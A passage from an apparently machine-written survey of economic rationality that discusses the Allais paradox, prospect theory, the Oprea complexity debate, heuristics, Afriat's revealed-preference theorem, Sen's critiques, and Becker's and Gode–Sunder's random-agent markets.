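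Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that under certain conditions the successive levels of the regress converge on a well-defined answer, so the regress does not prove that optimal search is impossible. But finding that answer is a harder problem than selling the house, and in practice a person must eventually rely on a rule she has not calculated. The defender can still say that experience teaches people rules close to the best ones. That is plausible for a grocer who sets prices every day, but less so for someone selling a house, because most people sell only a few in their lives.

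### The quality of a choice and the quality of the choosing

Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, distinguished two kinds of rationality that economists usually treat as one. A choice is substantively rational to the extent that it is right for the person's goal, and procedurally rational if the person reached it in an effective way, given what human minds can do.

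A sensible procedure doesn't always lead to the best choice. If offers run from $8,000 to $18,000 and waiting costs $200 a week, the best minimum is $16,000. A seller who knew this would have refused the first two offers and taken the third, as the seller in the table did. Her starting minimum was too high, but because she didn't know the range, it was sensible to begin high and adjust. With different offers, starting too high could have lost her money, but her procedure would have been just as sensible.

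Simon thought economists could often ignore how people reach decisions in simple situations, but that in complicated ones they need to know how people see the problem. Before companies had computers, he noted, treasurers decided on working capital with little attention to stocks of goods, while production managers decided on stocks without considering cash. Computers let executives consider more consequences at once, which changed their decisions even if the companies' goals stayed the same.

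He also thought economists had much to learn from computer scientists, who compare search methods by the amount of computation each requires. In *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, Bossaerts reviews two decades of research on how people handle computationally hard problems. He concludes that they neither follow the prescriptions of rational decision theory nor simply avoid such problems.

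### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the theory in 1953 with choices simple enough for anyone to understand. In a common version, a person first chooses between

- A: $1 million for certain;
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

She then chooses between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing;
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

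Many people choose A and D. They prefer not to risk a guaranteed million, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a much larger prize.

No expected-utility function fits both answers. Write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let nothing have a utility of 0. Choosing A over B means

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5).

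Choosing D over C means

0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

These contradict each other whatever numbers we choose, so extreme caution about money can't explain the pair.

The conflict is easier to see if each option is a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option she picks, $1 million each in the first choice and nothing in the second. The options differ only in the other 11 tickets. With one option, all 11 pay $1 million. With the other, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Expected utility theory requires her to ignore the 89 tickets, and then the two choices are the same.

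Even Leonard Savage, a leading defender of the theory, gave the common answers when Allais first asked him. He later decided he had made a mistake and changed one of them. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for both positions in 1974, most of those who had broken the rule continued to break it.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, repeated the test with ordinary sums. They asked students and university teachers to make hypothetical choices about money, mostly in Israeli pounds at a time when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month. Of 72 people, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble that offered a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. These preferences conflict by the same algebra as before. Some people may have answered carelessly because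 the choices were hypothetical, but carelessness pushes answers towards an even split and cannot produce two large, conflicting majorities.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a new formula. A gamble that gives x with probability p and y with probability q, and otherwise nothing, is worth

w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

This looks like expected utility but replaces both the utilities and the probabilities. The function v gives the value of a gain or loss, measured from a reference point that is usually the person's present position, whereas in the standard theory utility depends on her final wealth. The function w turns each probability into a decision weight. Kahneman and Tversky describe v as flattening as gains and losses get larger, and as generally steeper for losses than for gains. The weights are generally lower than the probabilities, except that people give too much weight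 to small probabilities.

The weights explain the Allais answers. If v(1) and v(5) are the values of $1 million and $5 million, choosing A now requires (1 − w(0.89))v(1) > w(0.10)v(5), and choosing D requires w(0.10)v(5) > w(0.11)v(1). Both can hold if w(0.11) and w(0.89) add up to less than 1. For instance, if w(0.89) = 0.80, w(0.11) = 0.15 and w(0.10) = 0.14, and $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much to her as $1 million, the three quantities are 0.20, 0.182 and 0.15 times v(1), so both inequalities hold.

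The other main results came from changing gains into losses and likely outcomes into unlikely ones:

| | Likely outcome | Very unlikely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 80% chose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 | 72% chose a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 over a certain 5 |
| Loss | 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000 | 83% chose a certain loss of 5 over a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 |

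Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely, but they do the reverse when the gain or loss is unlikely. Their choices about unlikely outcomes, shown in the right-hand column, would explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

Kahneman and Tversky also showed that people's choices depend on the reference point. They told one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. Both groups were choosing between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000, so an economist who considered only final wealth would have expected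 the same answers from both.

The original samples were small, with 64 to 141 people answering each question. Psychologists have since put 17 of the questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 12 of the 13 contrasts that support the theory appeared again. More than three-quarters of the effects were smaller than in 1979, so the pattern is real but the original figures probably exaggerate it.

Prospect theory does not answer Simon's objection. A person who followed its formula would have to value and weight every outcome, then add up the results, which is no easier than calculating expected utility. The theory describes which gambles people choose but does not explain how they choose them.

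### Risk or difficulty?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that the fourfold pattern has less to do with risk than with the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one gamble, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. In the lottery version, a person gets the contents of one box opened at random. In the version he calls the mirror, she gets the average of all the boxes, $22.50, for certain. The mirror involves no risk, so the price she puts on it cannot reflect her attitude to risk, and any price except $22.50 is a mistake.

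To find those prices, Oprea asked people to choose between the boxes and a series of rising guaranteed amounts. People made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

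Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data and concluded that many participants had been confused. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and 21% of all participants put a higher price on a 10% chance of $25 than on a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among those who answered every comprehension question correctly, the median price for a mirror was its exact value, but they still priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn presented the argument on the research-methods blog Data Colada.

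Confusion alone could produce the fourfold pattern. The right price for the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of the scale, so a random answer will usually be too high. For the mirror of a 90% chance, the right price is near the top, so a random answer will usually be too low.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that their error rate fell sharply as they worked through them. He also showed that among people who had made no errors, the average price of a mirror still differed from its true value in the usual direction, and about 75% of individual mispricings were in that direction. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remained. His critics revised their paper that July. In the new abstract, which Wu (2025) gives in *Comment on Oprea's latest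 AER paper*, they write that noisy answers can create the correlation as well.

The critics seem to be right about the people who understood the task. Most of them priced the mirrors at their exact value but priced the lotteries above or below their average payout, so risk affected their prices. Oprea's figure of 75% is weak evidence for his view, because random answers would also miss mostly in that direction. But he did show that asking people to price gambles from a list, as many experiments do, can make the difficulty of the task look like a taste for risk. This doubt applies less to the Allais choices, which only require a person to pick one of two options.

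Both sides accept that people depart from expected utility. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, denies that he rejected prospect theory, which was always meant to describe behaviour. The dispute matters most for judging welfare. If somebody overpays for insurance because she hates losses, a government has reason to respect her choice, but if she has misjudged its value, better information would help her.

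Economists do not agree on how to tell these cases apart. One method is to ask people how sure they are that they have chosen well. The *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* discusses a 2026 experiment in which Bernheim and colleagues tested whether such doubts reliably indicate a mistake. They compared three methods of finding mistakes, and each gave different results about which choices people could improve.

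Complexity can also be built into the maximising model. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) values a lottery p as

V(p) = expected utility of p − λC(p),

where C measures how complex the lottery is and λ how much the person minds. A positive λ means that of two lotteries with equal expected utility, she prefers the simpler one. This is Stigler's approach again, with difficulty treated as a cost, and Simon's objection applies to it as well. The formula fits somebody who dislikes complicated lotteries. If she actually used it, she would first have to work out the expected utility, which is the calculation that complexity is supposed to make hard.

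### When simple rules do better

Simon and Kahneman both treated simple methods of choosing mainly as a response to human limits. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks these methods can be better than calculation, even for someone who has a computer. Like Keynes, he separates risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. The Allais choices and Oprea's boxes involve only risk.

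One of his rules, called take-the-best, predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger looks first at the most reliable clue, such as whether one is the national capital. If that clue does not separate the cities, they move to the next, and stop at the first one that does. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit the two methods, with 77% correct answers against 75%. On new data take-the-best was more accurate, with 71% against 68%.

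This happens because a flexible method also fits the accidents in past data, which will not happen again. The same problem affects investors. In standard portfolio theory, an investor estimates the average return on each asset and how the returns move together, then calculates the best mixture. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 versions of this method in 2009, and none was consistently better than dividing the money equally. They estimated that with 25 assets, the basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division.

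People with enough knowledge should still calculate. The investor with 3,000 months of data from an unchanging market should do so, as should the house seller who knows the true range of offers, since no rule of thumb can beat the best minimum on average. Gigerenzer claims that people seldom have such knowledge, and some of his evidence comes from business. He and Florian Artinger found that almost all the German used-car dealers they studied priced cars by satisficing, setting a price and cutting it if the car had not sold after some weeks.

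A defender of maximisation may say that a person who uses a simple rule because it works better is still maximising. But to choose the rule for that reason, the person would have to know which rules work in which settings, and finding that out leads back to the regress.

### Simon and Coase

Like Coase, Simon complained that economic theory leaves out the organisation of firms. He wrote in 1955 that if everybody had the powers of the standard maximiser, the problems of a firm's internal structure would largely disappear. His 1951 account of why workers accept orders was also close to one Coase gave in 1937. Simon argued that a worker who does not much mind which of several tasks he does will let an employer choose among them for little extra pay, and that the employer gains by waiting to decide until he knows what he needs.

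Simon wanted a better model of how people choose, based on psychology and problem-solving computer programs. But Coase was content to wait for biologists to explain human nature, and to study contracts, firms and laws in the meantime.

Simon's 1978 lecture gives Coase some support. Simon pointed out that economists who compare institutions ask, for example, when people will prefer an employment contract to a series of sales, not at exactly what wage. A satisficer will choose the better arrangement as long as the difference is large and obvious. Simon observed that his 1951 paper, in which both sides maximised utility, had used a theorem and fifteen numbered equations to reach a conclusion he could have explained in a few sentences.

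Coase's approach is less reliable where people don't notice the difference. Simon cites research by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues on American property owners in flood-prone areas. Many knew little about the insurance on offer, its price or the danger, and whether they bought it depended more on their own experience of floods than on the facts. Coase would have wanted to compare voluntary flood insurance with a legal requirement to buy it, and anyone making that comparison needs to know how these owners decide.

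## Whether utility maximisation can be tested

The Allais choices contradict expected utility theory, but not the broader claim that people maximise utility, because someone who makes these choices may still rank all four gambles consistently. It is harder to say what behaviour, if any, would contradict the broader claim.

### Payoffs and utility

In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, Geoffrey Hodgson (2012) argues that none would. He distinguishes the claim that people maximise utility from the claim that they maximise a payoff others can measure, usually money, and he thinks experiments have refuted the claim about payoffs. His main example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people refuse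 low offers. Joseph Henrich and colleagues also found that play varies a good deal between cultures.

Hodgson thinks no evidence could refute the claim that people maximise utility, because nobody can observe utility. If a player turns down 2 out of 10, an economist can say that she values fairness more than the 2. Hodgson gives the example of voting in an earlier working paper with the same title (2003). Some early models predicted that nobody would vote in a large election, since voting takes trouble and one vote almost never changes the result. People voted anyway, which refuted those models, but theorists kept the assumption of maximisation and added a utility from the act of voting, which brought the models closer to the real turnout.

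In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland pointed out that a critic can never prove that a consumer maximises nothing, because she might be maximising something the critic has not thought of. Hodgson accepts that the assumption of utility maximisation is not a tautology, because it might be false, and that every science relies on some claims it can't test. But he objects that a theory that fits everything explains little, much as Coase had complained that utility theory is largely sterile.

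Stigler had answered the charge of tautology in 1984. He admitted that an economist could describe a drunk who wrecks his car as efficiently combining a taste for speed with a taste for liquor. He said economists generally avoid this by assuming that people are on average right about the consequences of their actions. On this assumption, people buy medicine to get well, for instance, and choose an occupation with a reasonably good idea of how it compares with others.

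This assumption could turn out to be false. If patients bought a useless medicine for decades, that would count against it, but only because Stigler also assumes that they want to get well. If they may simply like taking pills, the sales are no evidence either way. Hodgson makes the same point about Becker's predictions, which he says always depend on additional assumptions about what people want. So Stigler showed that economists' theories can be wrong, which Hodgson does not deny, but not how to test maximisation by itself.

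### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's method of revealed preference comes closer to a test because it assumes almost nothing about what people want, though it does assume that their tastes stay the same. Suppose a shopper buys only apples and nuts, and prefers more of either to less.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a nut | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
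| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 nuts | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 nuts | 10 | 8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 2 left over to spend on more fruit or nuts, so her choice reveals that she prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and had 2 left over, so she reveals the opposite. No stable ranking fits both choices. (If we did not assume that she prefers more to less, we could say that she is indifferent between all baskets, and then any purchase would fit.)

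The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If her choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she likes basket x at least as much as basket y, she must never buy y when x would have been cheaper. The rule has to cover chains because with three or more goods she can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x without any two of her choices contradicting each other.

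In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that maximisation requires nothing more than this of a finite set of purchases. If the purchases obey the axiom, there is a utility function, increasing in every good, that the shopper could have been maximising. If they break it, there is none. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For each purchase i, look for a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which is roughly the utility of one more unit of money. They must satisfy

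Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ(cost of basket i at prices j − cost of basket j at prices j)

for every pair of purchases. For our shopper this means

U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂

U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁.

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. If she had instead bought 4 apples and 3 nuts on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 nuts on Tuesday, each basket would have cost 10 on the day she bought it and 11 on the other day. The conditions would then hold with both utilities equal to 0 and both λs equal to 1, so she would pass the test.

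Since most people break the axiom somewhere, economists usually report how badly they break it. Afriat's efficiency index measures this by shrinking the shopper's budgets. It counts a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the table, she spent 10 each day, and the basket she passed over cost 8. With e above 0.8, her two choices still reveal contradictory preferences. At 0.8 she could only just have afforded the other basket, so neither choice reveals a strict preference, and the index is 0.8. If she prefers Tuesday's basket, she wasted 2 of her 10 on Monday, because she could have bought that basket for 8.

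An index of 1 normally means she is perfectly consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes an exception when two baskets cost the same. If apples and nuts had both cost 1 on Monday, each basket would have cost 6. Her purchases would still break the axiom, but even the smallest cut in her budget would remove the contradiction, so the index would be 1.

Two days of shopping make a weak test. On each day, only a third of the baskets that use up her money would have cost less than 10 on the other day. She contradicts herself only if she picks one of these both times, so a shopper who chose at random would pass eight times in nine. Adding goods makes the test weaker. In Crawford and Tian's example with two budgets, 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. They also prove that, for any fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100% exponentially as the number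 of goods rises, as long as relative prices keep varying. A demanding test therefore needs many choices among few goods.

### How people score

Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran such a test on a sample of 1,182 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). Each person made 25 choices, dividing money between two accounts at rates that changed every time. The computer then picked one choice and one of its two accounts, with equal odds, and paid the person what they had put there. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher.

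Households also had 15–19% more wealth than others with similar income, education and family structure if the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher. Choi and colleagues see this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. The main estimate comes from 517 households and can't show that consistency made anyone richer. But if inconsistent answers were only accidental mouse movements, they should have been unrelated to wealth.

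Very few people are perfectly consistent. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three accounts without knowing the exact odds for two of them. Only 20 people never broke the axiom. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly on the natural assumption that the three accounts were equally likely to pay. Consistency scores were about as high as in a matching experiment in which people knew all the odds, so the missing odds don't explain the inconsistency.

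These results answer part of Hodgson's argument. The claim that each person has stable tastes and always maximises is testable, and for most people it is false. Economists who defend maximisation with this evidence are defending an approximation, and Afriat's theorem does not determine how low a score must be before the approximation fails. Economists usually compare people's scores with those of a computer that chooses at random. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar test to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, whose scores averaged 0.941. Only 1.5% of the random choosers scored above 0.9.

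Chen and colleagues also had two years of the same customers' shopping records. From each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables, they calculated an average index of 0.946, almost the same as in the experiment. But customers' consistency about money in the experiment was uncorrelated with their consistency in buying food. This counts against the idea of a general ability to choose consistently, although scores on different tasks within an experiment were moderately related.

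Another problem is that many of the high supermarket scores may reflect steady habits more than attention to prices. When Chen and colleagues shuffled each customer's spending shares among the months, only 23% of customers did significantly better than their own shuffled choices, compared with 77% in the experiment. Someone who spends about the same share on meat every month will score well whether or not the shares are shuffled.

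Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, reached a much less favourable result using daily, barcode-level records of purchases by 1,664 Danish households in 2015. They estimate that inconsistent choices cost the average household almost half its budget for everyday shopping. People who felt stressed or anxious did better than others in similar circumstances, perhaps because worry made them more attentive to prices.

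The gap between about 5% in China and almost half in Denmark is probably due more to the method than to differences between the shoppers. Chen and colleagues added up a month's purchases in two broad categories, which hides most small inconsistencies. Daily records exaggerate inconsistency, because a family with coffee in the cupboard will ignore a bargain on coffee, and a family that had chicken yesterday may want fish today. Crawford and Pless reply that inconsistencies produced by the data would not be related to people's feelings. That is a good reason to think they have measured something about the shoppers, but anxious people might also plan their meals more or keep less in the cupboard, so the inconsistencies may not be waste.

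### Rules of thumb and rats

Someone can score high without maximising in any ordinary sense. In the Dutch experiment, a person who put everything into the same account every time would score 1, even though that account was often the more expensive one and both were equally likely to pay. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, which should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733 on the combined data.

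Some sensible rules of thumb also pass the test. A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on nuts will never break the axiom, because Ann, who maximises a × n, would buy the same things. Chen and colleagues cite work by Geoffroy de Clippel and others, who found that people with consistent choices often rely on rules that imitate a utility function. This doesn't matter to an economist who only wants to predict purchases, but it means the test can't settle the argument with Simon, which is about how people decide.

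Even animals may pass a test of utility maximisation. In *Demand curves for animal consumers* (1981), Kagel, Battalio and colleagues reported that their animals' demand curves sloped downwards, even after the experimenters compensated the animals for the loss of income that a price rise brings. Coase cited this research when he extended the logic of choice to the rat, the cat and the octopus.

Hodgson's 2003 paper dismisses compensated demand as a thought experiment. He argues that compensation must leave the consumer at the same level of utility, which nobody can measure. The objection applies to the version in most textbooks, but not to the one Kagel, Battalio and Green used in their animal experiments, described in *Commodity-choice behavior I*, a chapter of their 1995 book. The experimenter gives the animal just enough extra income to buy what it bought before the price change, which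 does not require knowing the animal's utility.

Suppose a rat has 100 lever presses a day, and each press buys a sip of cola or a sip of lemonade. It takes 60 sips of cola and 40 of lemonade. The experimenter then doubles the price of cola to 2 presses and gives the rat 60 extra presses, so that it can still get its old drinks. If the rat now took 70 sips of cola and 20 of lemonade, it would use all 160 presses. At the old prices this new combination would have taken only 90 presses, so the rat would have rejected it when it could have had it, then chosen it when the old combination was still available, which breaks the axiom. A rat or person whose compensated demand for a good rises with its price therefore fails the test, whatever their utility may be.

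The result on its own is weak evidence that rats maximise, because a rat that pressed the levers at random would also get less of whichever drink became more expensive. It would spend about half its presses on each drink, whatever the prices. Becker had shown the same for human consumers in 1962. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, also found that large changes in the relative prices of essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour.

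If rats' choices are indeed consistent, then consistency in people's choices is not evidence that they reason about them. Hodgson concludes that a theory that also applies to rats leaves out everything specifically human, such as culture and institutions. He is right, but a theory is not worse just because it applies more widely. Like Coase's complaint, the omission matters only if the theory is supposed to explain why people want what they want.

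### Acting against one's own preference

Amartya Sen objects to using a single ranking for a person's choices, wants and welfare, and his objection would stand even if everyone passed the test. Hodgson quotes Sen's remark in "Rational Fools" (1977) that someone with no use for distinctions between these concepts "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen distinguished two reasons for helping others. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare improves when you succeed. If the news doesn't make you feel worse off but you act because you think the torture is wrong, you are acting from commitment. In the clearest cases of commitment, a person knowingly chooses an option that is worse for him than another available one.

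Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he would have lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners while still wanting the large one.

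An economist can reply that the boy's utility function includes good manners, and a person who always keeps to his principles may pass Afriat's test perfectly. But his utility then no longer measures how well off he is. Commitment, like the self-deceit Smith described, is a stronger objection to measuring welfare by people's choices than to predicting those choices.

### The last apple

In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), Sen questioned whether anyone can judge consistency from choices alone. In his example, a guest is offered a bowl with one apple left. She would like the apple but doesn't want to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the bowl held two apples, she would take one.

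A guest who takes nothing when there is one apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two, is inconsistent by the usual standard. The second apple should make no difference to whether she prefers an apple to nothing, so no utility function over "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. Yet her behaviour makes sense once we know that she wants fruit and also wants to be polite. Sen concluded that we can call two choices inconsistent only if we know something about what the chooser is trying to do, whereas two statements can contradict each other on their own.

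The usual reply is that we have described her options badly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different acts, and she can rank the second above having nothing and the first below it. Her choices then fit a utility function. This description seems right, but accepting it concedes Sen's point, because we needed to know about her manners to find it.

Redescribing options also creates a problem for the test. If an economist may do it whenever choices conflict, he can treat Monday's nuts as a different good from Tuesday's in the case of the shopper who bought apples and nuts. The shopper can then rank Monday's baskets one way and Tuesday's another without contradiction. Since no two occasions are exactly alike, the economist could do this with any set of choices.

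Hodgson's main reply to revealed preference is that inconsistent choices can never refute the assumption of fixed preferences. He writes utility as U = f(X, E), where X is what a person consumes and E is everything else about the situation. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A defender of the assumption can say that the C they rejected and the C they chose were not quite the same, because E had changed. Someone who orders steak one evening and fish another, for example, may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between.

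Strictly speaking, he is right. Afriat's theorem tests maximisation together with the assumption that nothing else important has changed, so a defender of maximisation can always attribute contradictory choices to some other change. That defence is more plausible in some cases than in others. Meat prices, family meals and much else changed for Chinese shoppers between January 2019 and December 2020. Much less is likely to change while a Dutch adult makes 25 similar choices on one screen, so contradictions among those choices are better evidence against maximisation.

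To keep utility maximisation testable, economists need a rule about which differences between outcomes count. In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule the last apple counts as a different outcome, but Monday's nuts probably don't. But someone must then decide which preferences are rational, and economists adopted revealed preference partly to avoid that question.

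Another approach is to require that a new description make a new prediction. If the guest is being polite, she should also leave the last biscuit and the last comfortable chair, and she should take the last apple once her host tells her that there are more in the kitchen. If she does none of these things, politeness was the wrong explanation. "Monday's nuts" yields no such prediction, because it describes only choices made on a day that has passed.

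## How much market outcomes depend on individual rationality

Afriat's theorem applies to one shopper at a time, but economists usually want to explain prices and total sales, which can behave quite differently from individuals. Total purchases of a good may fall when its price rises even if no buyer chooses consistently. A market can also be unstable when everyone in it maximises.

### Becker's random shoppers

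In "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962), Becker imagined people who spend their whole income but choose at random, so that every basket on the budget line is equally likely. Suppose each person has an income of 12 and can buy only apples and nuts, which cost 1 each. A shopper may buy from 0 to 12 apples, with an average of 6. If the price of an apple doubles, nobody can afford more than 6 apples and the average falls to 3.

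Some of this fall happens because the price rise makes people poorer. Raising everyone's income to 18 removes that effect, because 18 is just enough to buy the old average basket of 6 apples and 6 nuts. A shopper can then buy up to 9 apples, and the average is 4.5, still below 6.

| Price of an apple | Income | Most apples a shopper can buy | Average for random shoppers | Apples bought by a maximiser of a × n |
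|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The last two columns match because someone who maximises a × n, as Ann did, always spends half her income on each good. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the match does not depend on every basket being equally likely. If people spend random shares of an income I on apples, and the average share is ᾱ, then the average purchase at price p is

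ᾱI/p.

This quantity falls as p rises, and it is what a maximiser would buy if she always spent the fraction ᾱ of her income on apples. An economist who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases apart. Peck's formula assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes, but the quantity would still fall if the share rose by a smaller proportion than the price. If the price doubled, for example, people would buy more apples only if the share more than doubled.

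The result applies to groups, because a single shopper who chooses at random may buy 2 apples before the price rise and 5 after it. With a hundred such shoppers, the average number of apples bought at the original prices will be within about 0.7 of 6 about 95% of the time, so a fall to 3 or even 4.5 is easy to detect.

Becker also considered people at the other extreme, who try to keep buying what they bought before. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that a change in the budget forces some of them to buy something different. Someone who used to buy 10 apples and 2 nuts cannot do so at the new price, even with an income of 18, because that buys at most 9 apples.

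Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", a line that Sundstrom (2014) quotes and qualifies in *Gary Becker, RIP*. Becker wanted to protect standard price theory from critics who called its consumers unrealistic. But his argument also weakens the evidence that consumers are rational. He admitted that downward-sloping demand curves are as consistent with households acting "as if" they were irrational as with their acting as if they were rational, in a passage reprinted by Murray (2024) in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, adds that it is strange to defend an assumption by showing that it is unnecessary.

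Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, objected in 1962 that Becker had left out the hardest part of a theory of markets, which is explaining why prices move towards equilibrium. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) summarises the objection. Becker's shoppers respond to prices set by somebody else, presumably firms that notice what is selling and react sensibly. The behaviour of random shoppers who never revise their plans does not explain why prices would move towards equilibrium.

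### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) provided a possible answer to Kirzner. They simulated a double auction, a market in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and the two sides trade when a bid meets an offer. Economists had run such auctions with human traders since the 1950s, giving each buyer a value for the good and each seller a cost. Gode and Sunder replaced the humans with "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random bids and offers. In one version, the programs could name any price within a wide range. In the other, a budget rule kept buyers from bidding more than their value and sellers from asking less than their cost.

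Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the total gain from trade divided by the largest possible gain. With the budget rule, efficiency was close to 100%, about as high as with human traders. Without the rule, it was lower and varied a good deal from one market to another.

A small market shows why the rule matters so much. One buyer values the good at 10 and another at 4. One seller can supply a unit for 2 and another for 8. The best outcome is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, which produces a gain of 8. If all four name random prices between 0 and 10, both buyers will eventually buy and both sellers will sell, for a total gain of (10 + 4) − (2 + 8) = 4, half the maximum.

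Under the rule, one buyer and one seller at a time meet and name random prices within their limits. The buyer with the value of 10 can bid higher than the other buyer, and the seller with the cost of 2 can ask for less than the other seller, so these two are the most likely to agree. They make the first trade about 71% of the time, after which the other two cannot trade. In the remaining cases the total gain is still 4. The average gain is about 6.8, or 86% of the maximum.

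Gode and Sunder credited the high efficiency largely to the structure of the auction, not to the traders' motives or intelligence. That is only partly right, because obeying the budget rule takes some intelligence. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she does not have, but not from paying 9 for something worth 4 to her. To obey the rule, a trader has to know what the good is worth to her and refuse to trade at a loss. She does not have to look for the best price, learn from earlier trades or guess what others will do.

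A market can be efficient even when its prices are away from equilibrium. Gode and Sunder reported that prices in the markets with the budget rule moved towards equilibrium, but Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be well away from it when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose five sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 2, and only two buyers each want a unit, which they value at 10. Competition should push the price down to 2, since any seller left out would undercut the others. Random sellers never ask for less than 2 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price is higher. Both buyers still get a unit and the full gain of 16 is made, but the sellers keep a share of it that competition would have given to the buyers. Cliff and Bruten found that they could predict the size of these gaps between average and equilibrium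 prices from the probabilities alone.

So the budget rule and the auction can ensure that most worthwhile trades take place, but traders need some ability to react if prices are to settle near equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten gave trading programs a little of this ability by having them adjust their profit margins after seeing other traders' bids and offers, and the programs' prices came much closer to equilibrium.

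The trading rules also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats Gode and Sunder's simulation and finds that their results depend crucially on a detail of the auction's procedure that other researchers had overlooked. This fits Coase's complaint that economists ignored the rulebooks of stock exchanges.

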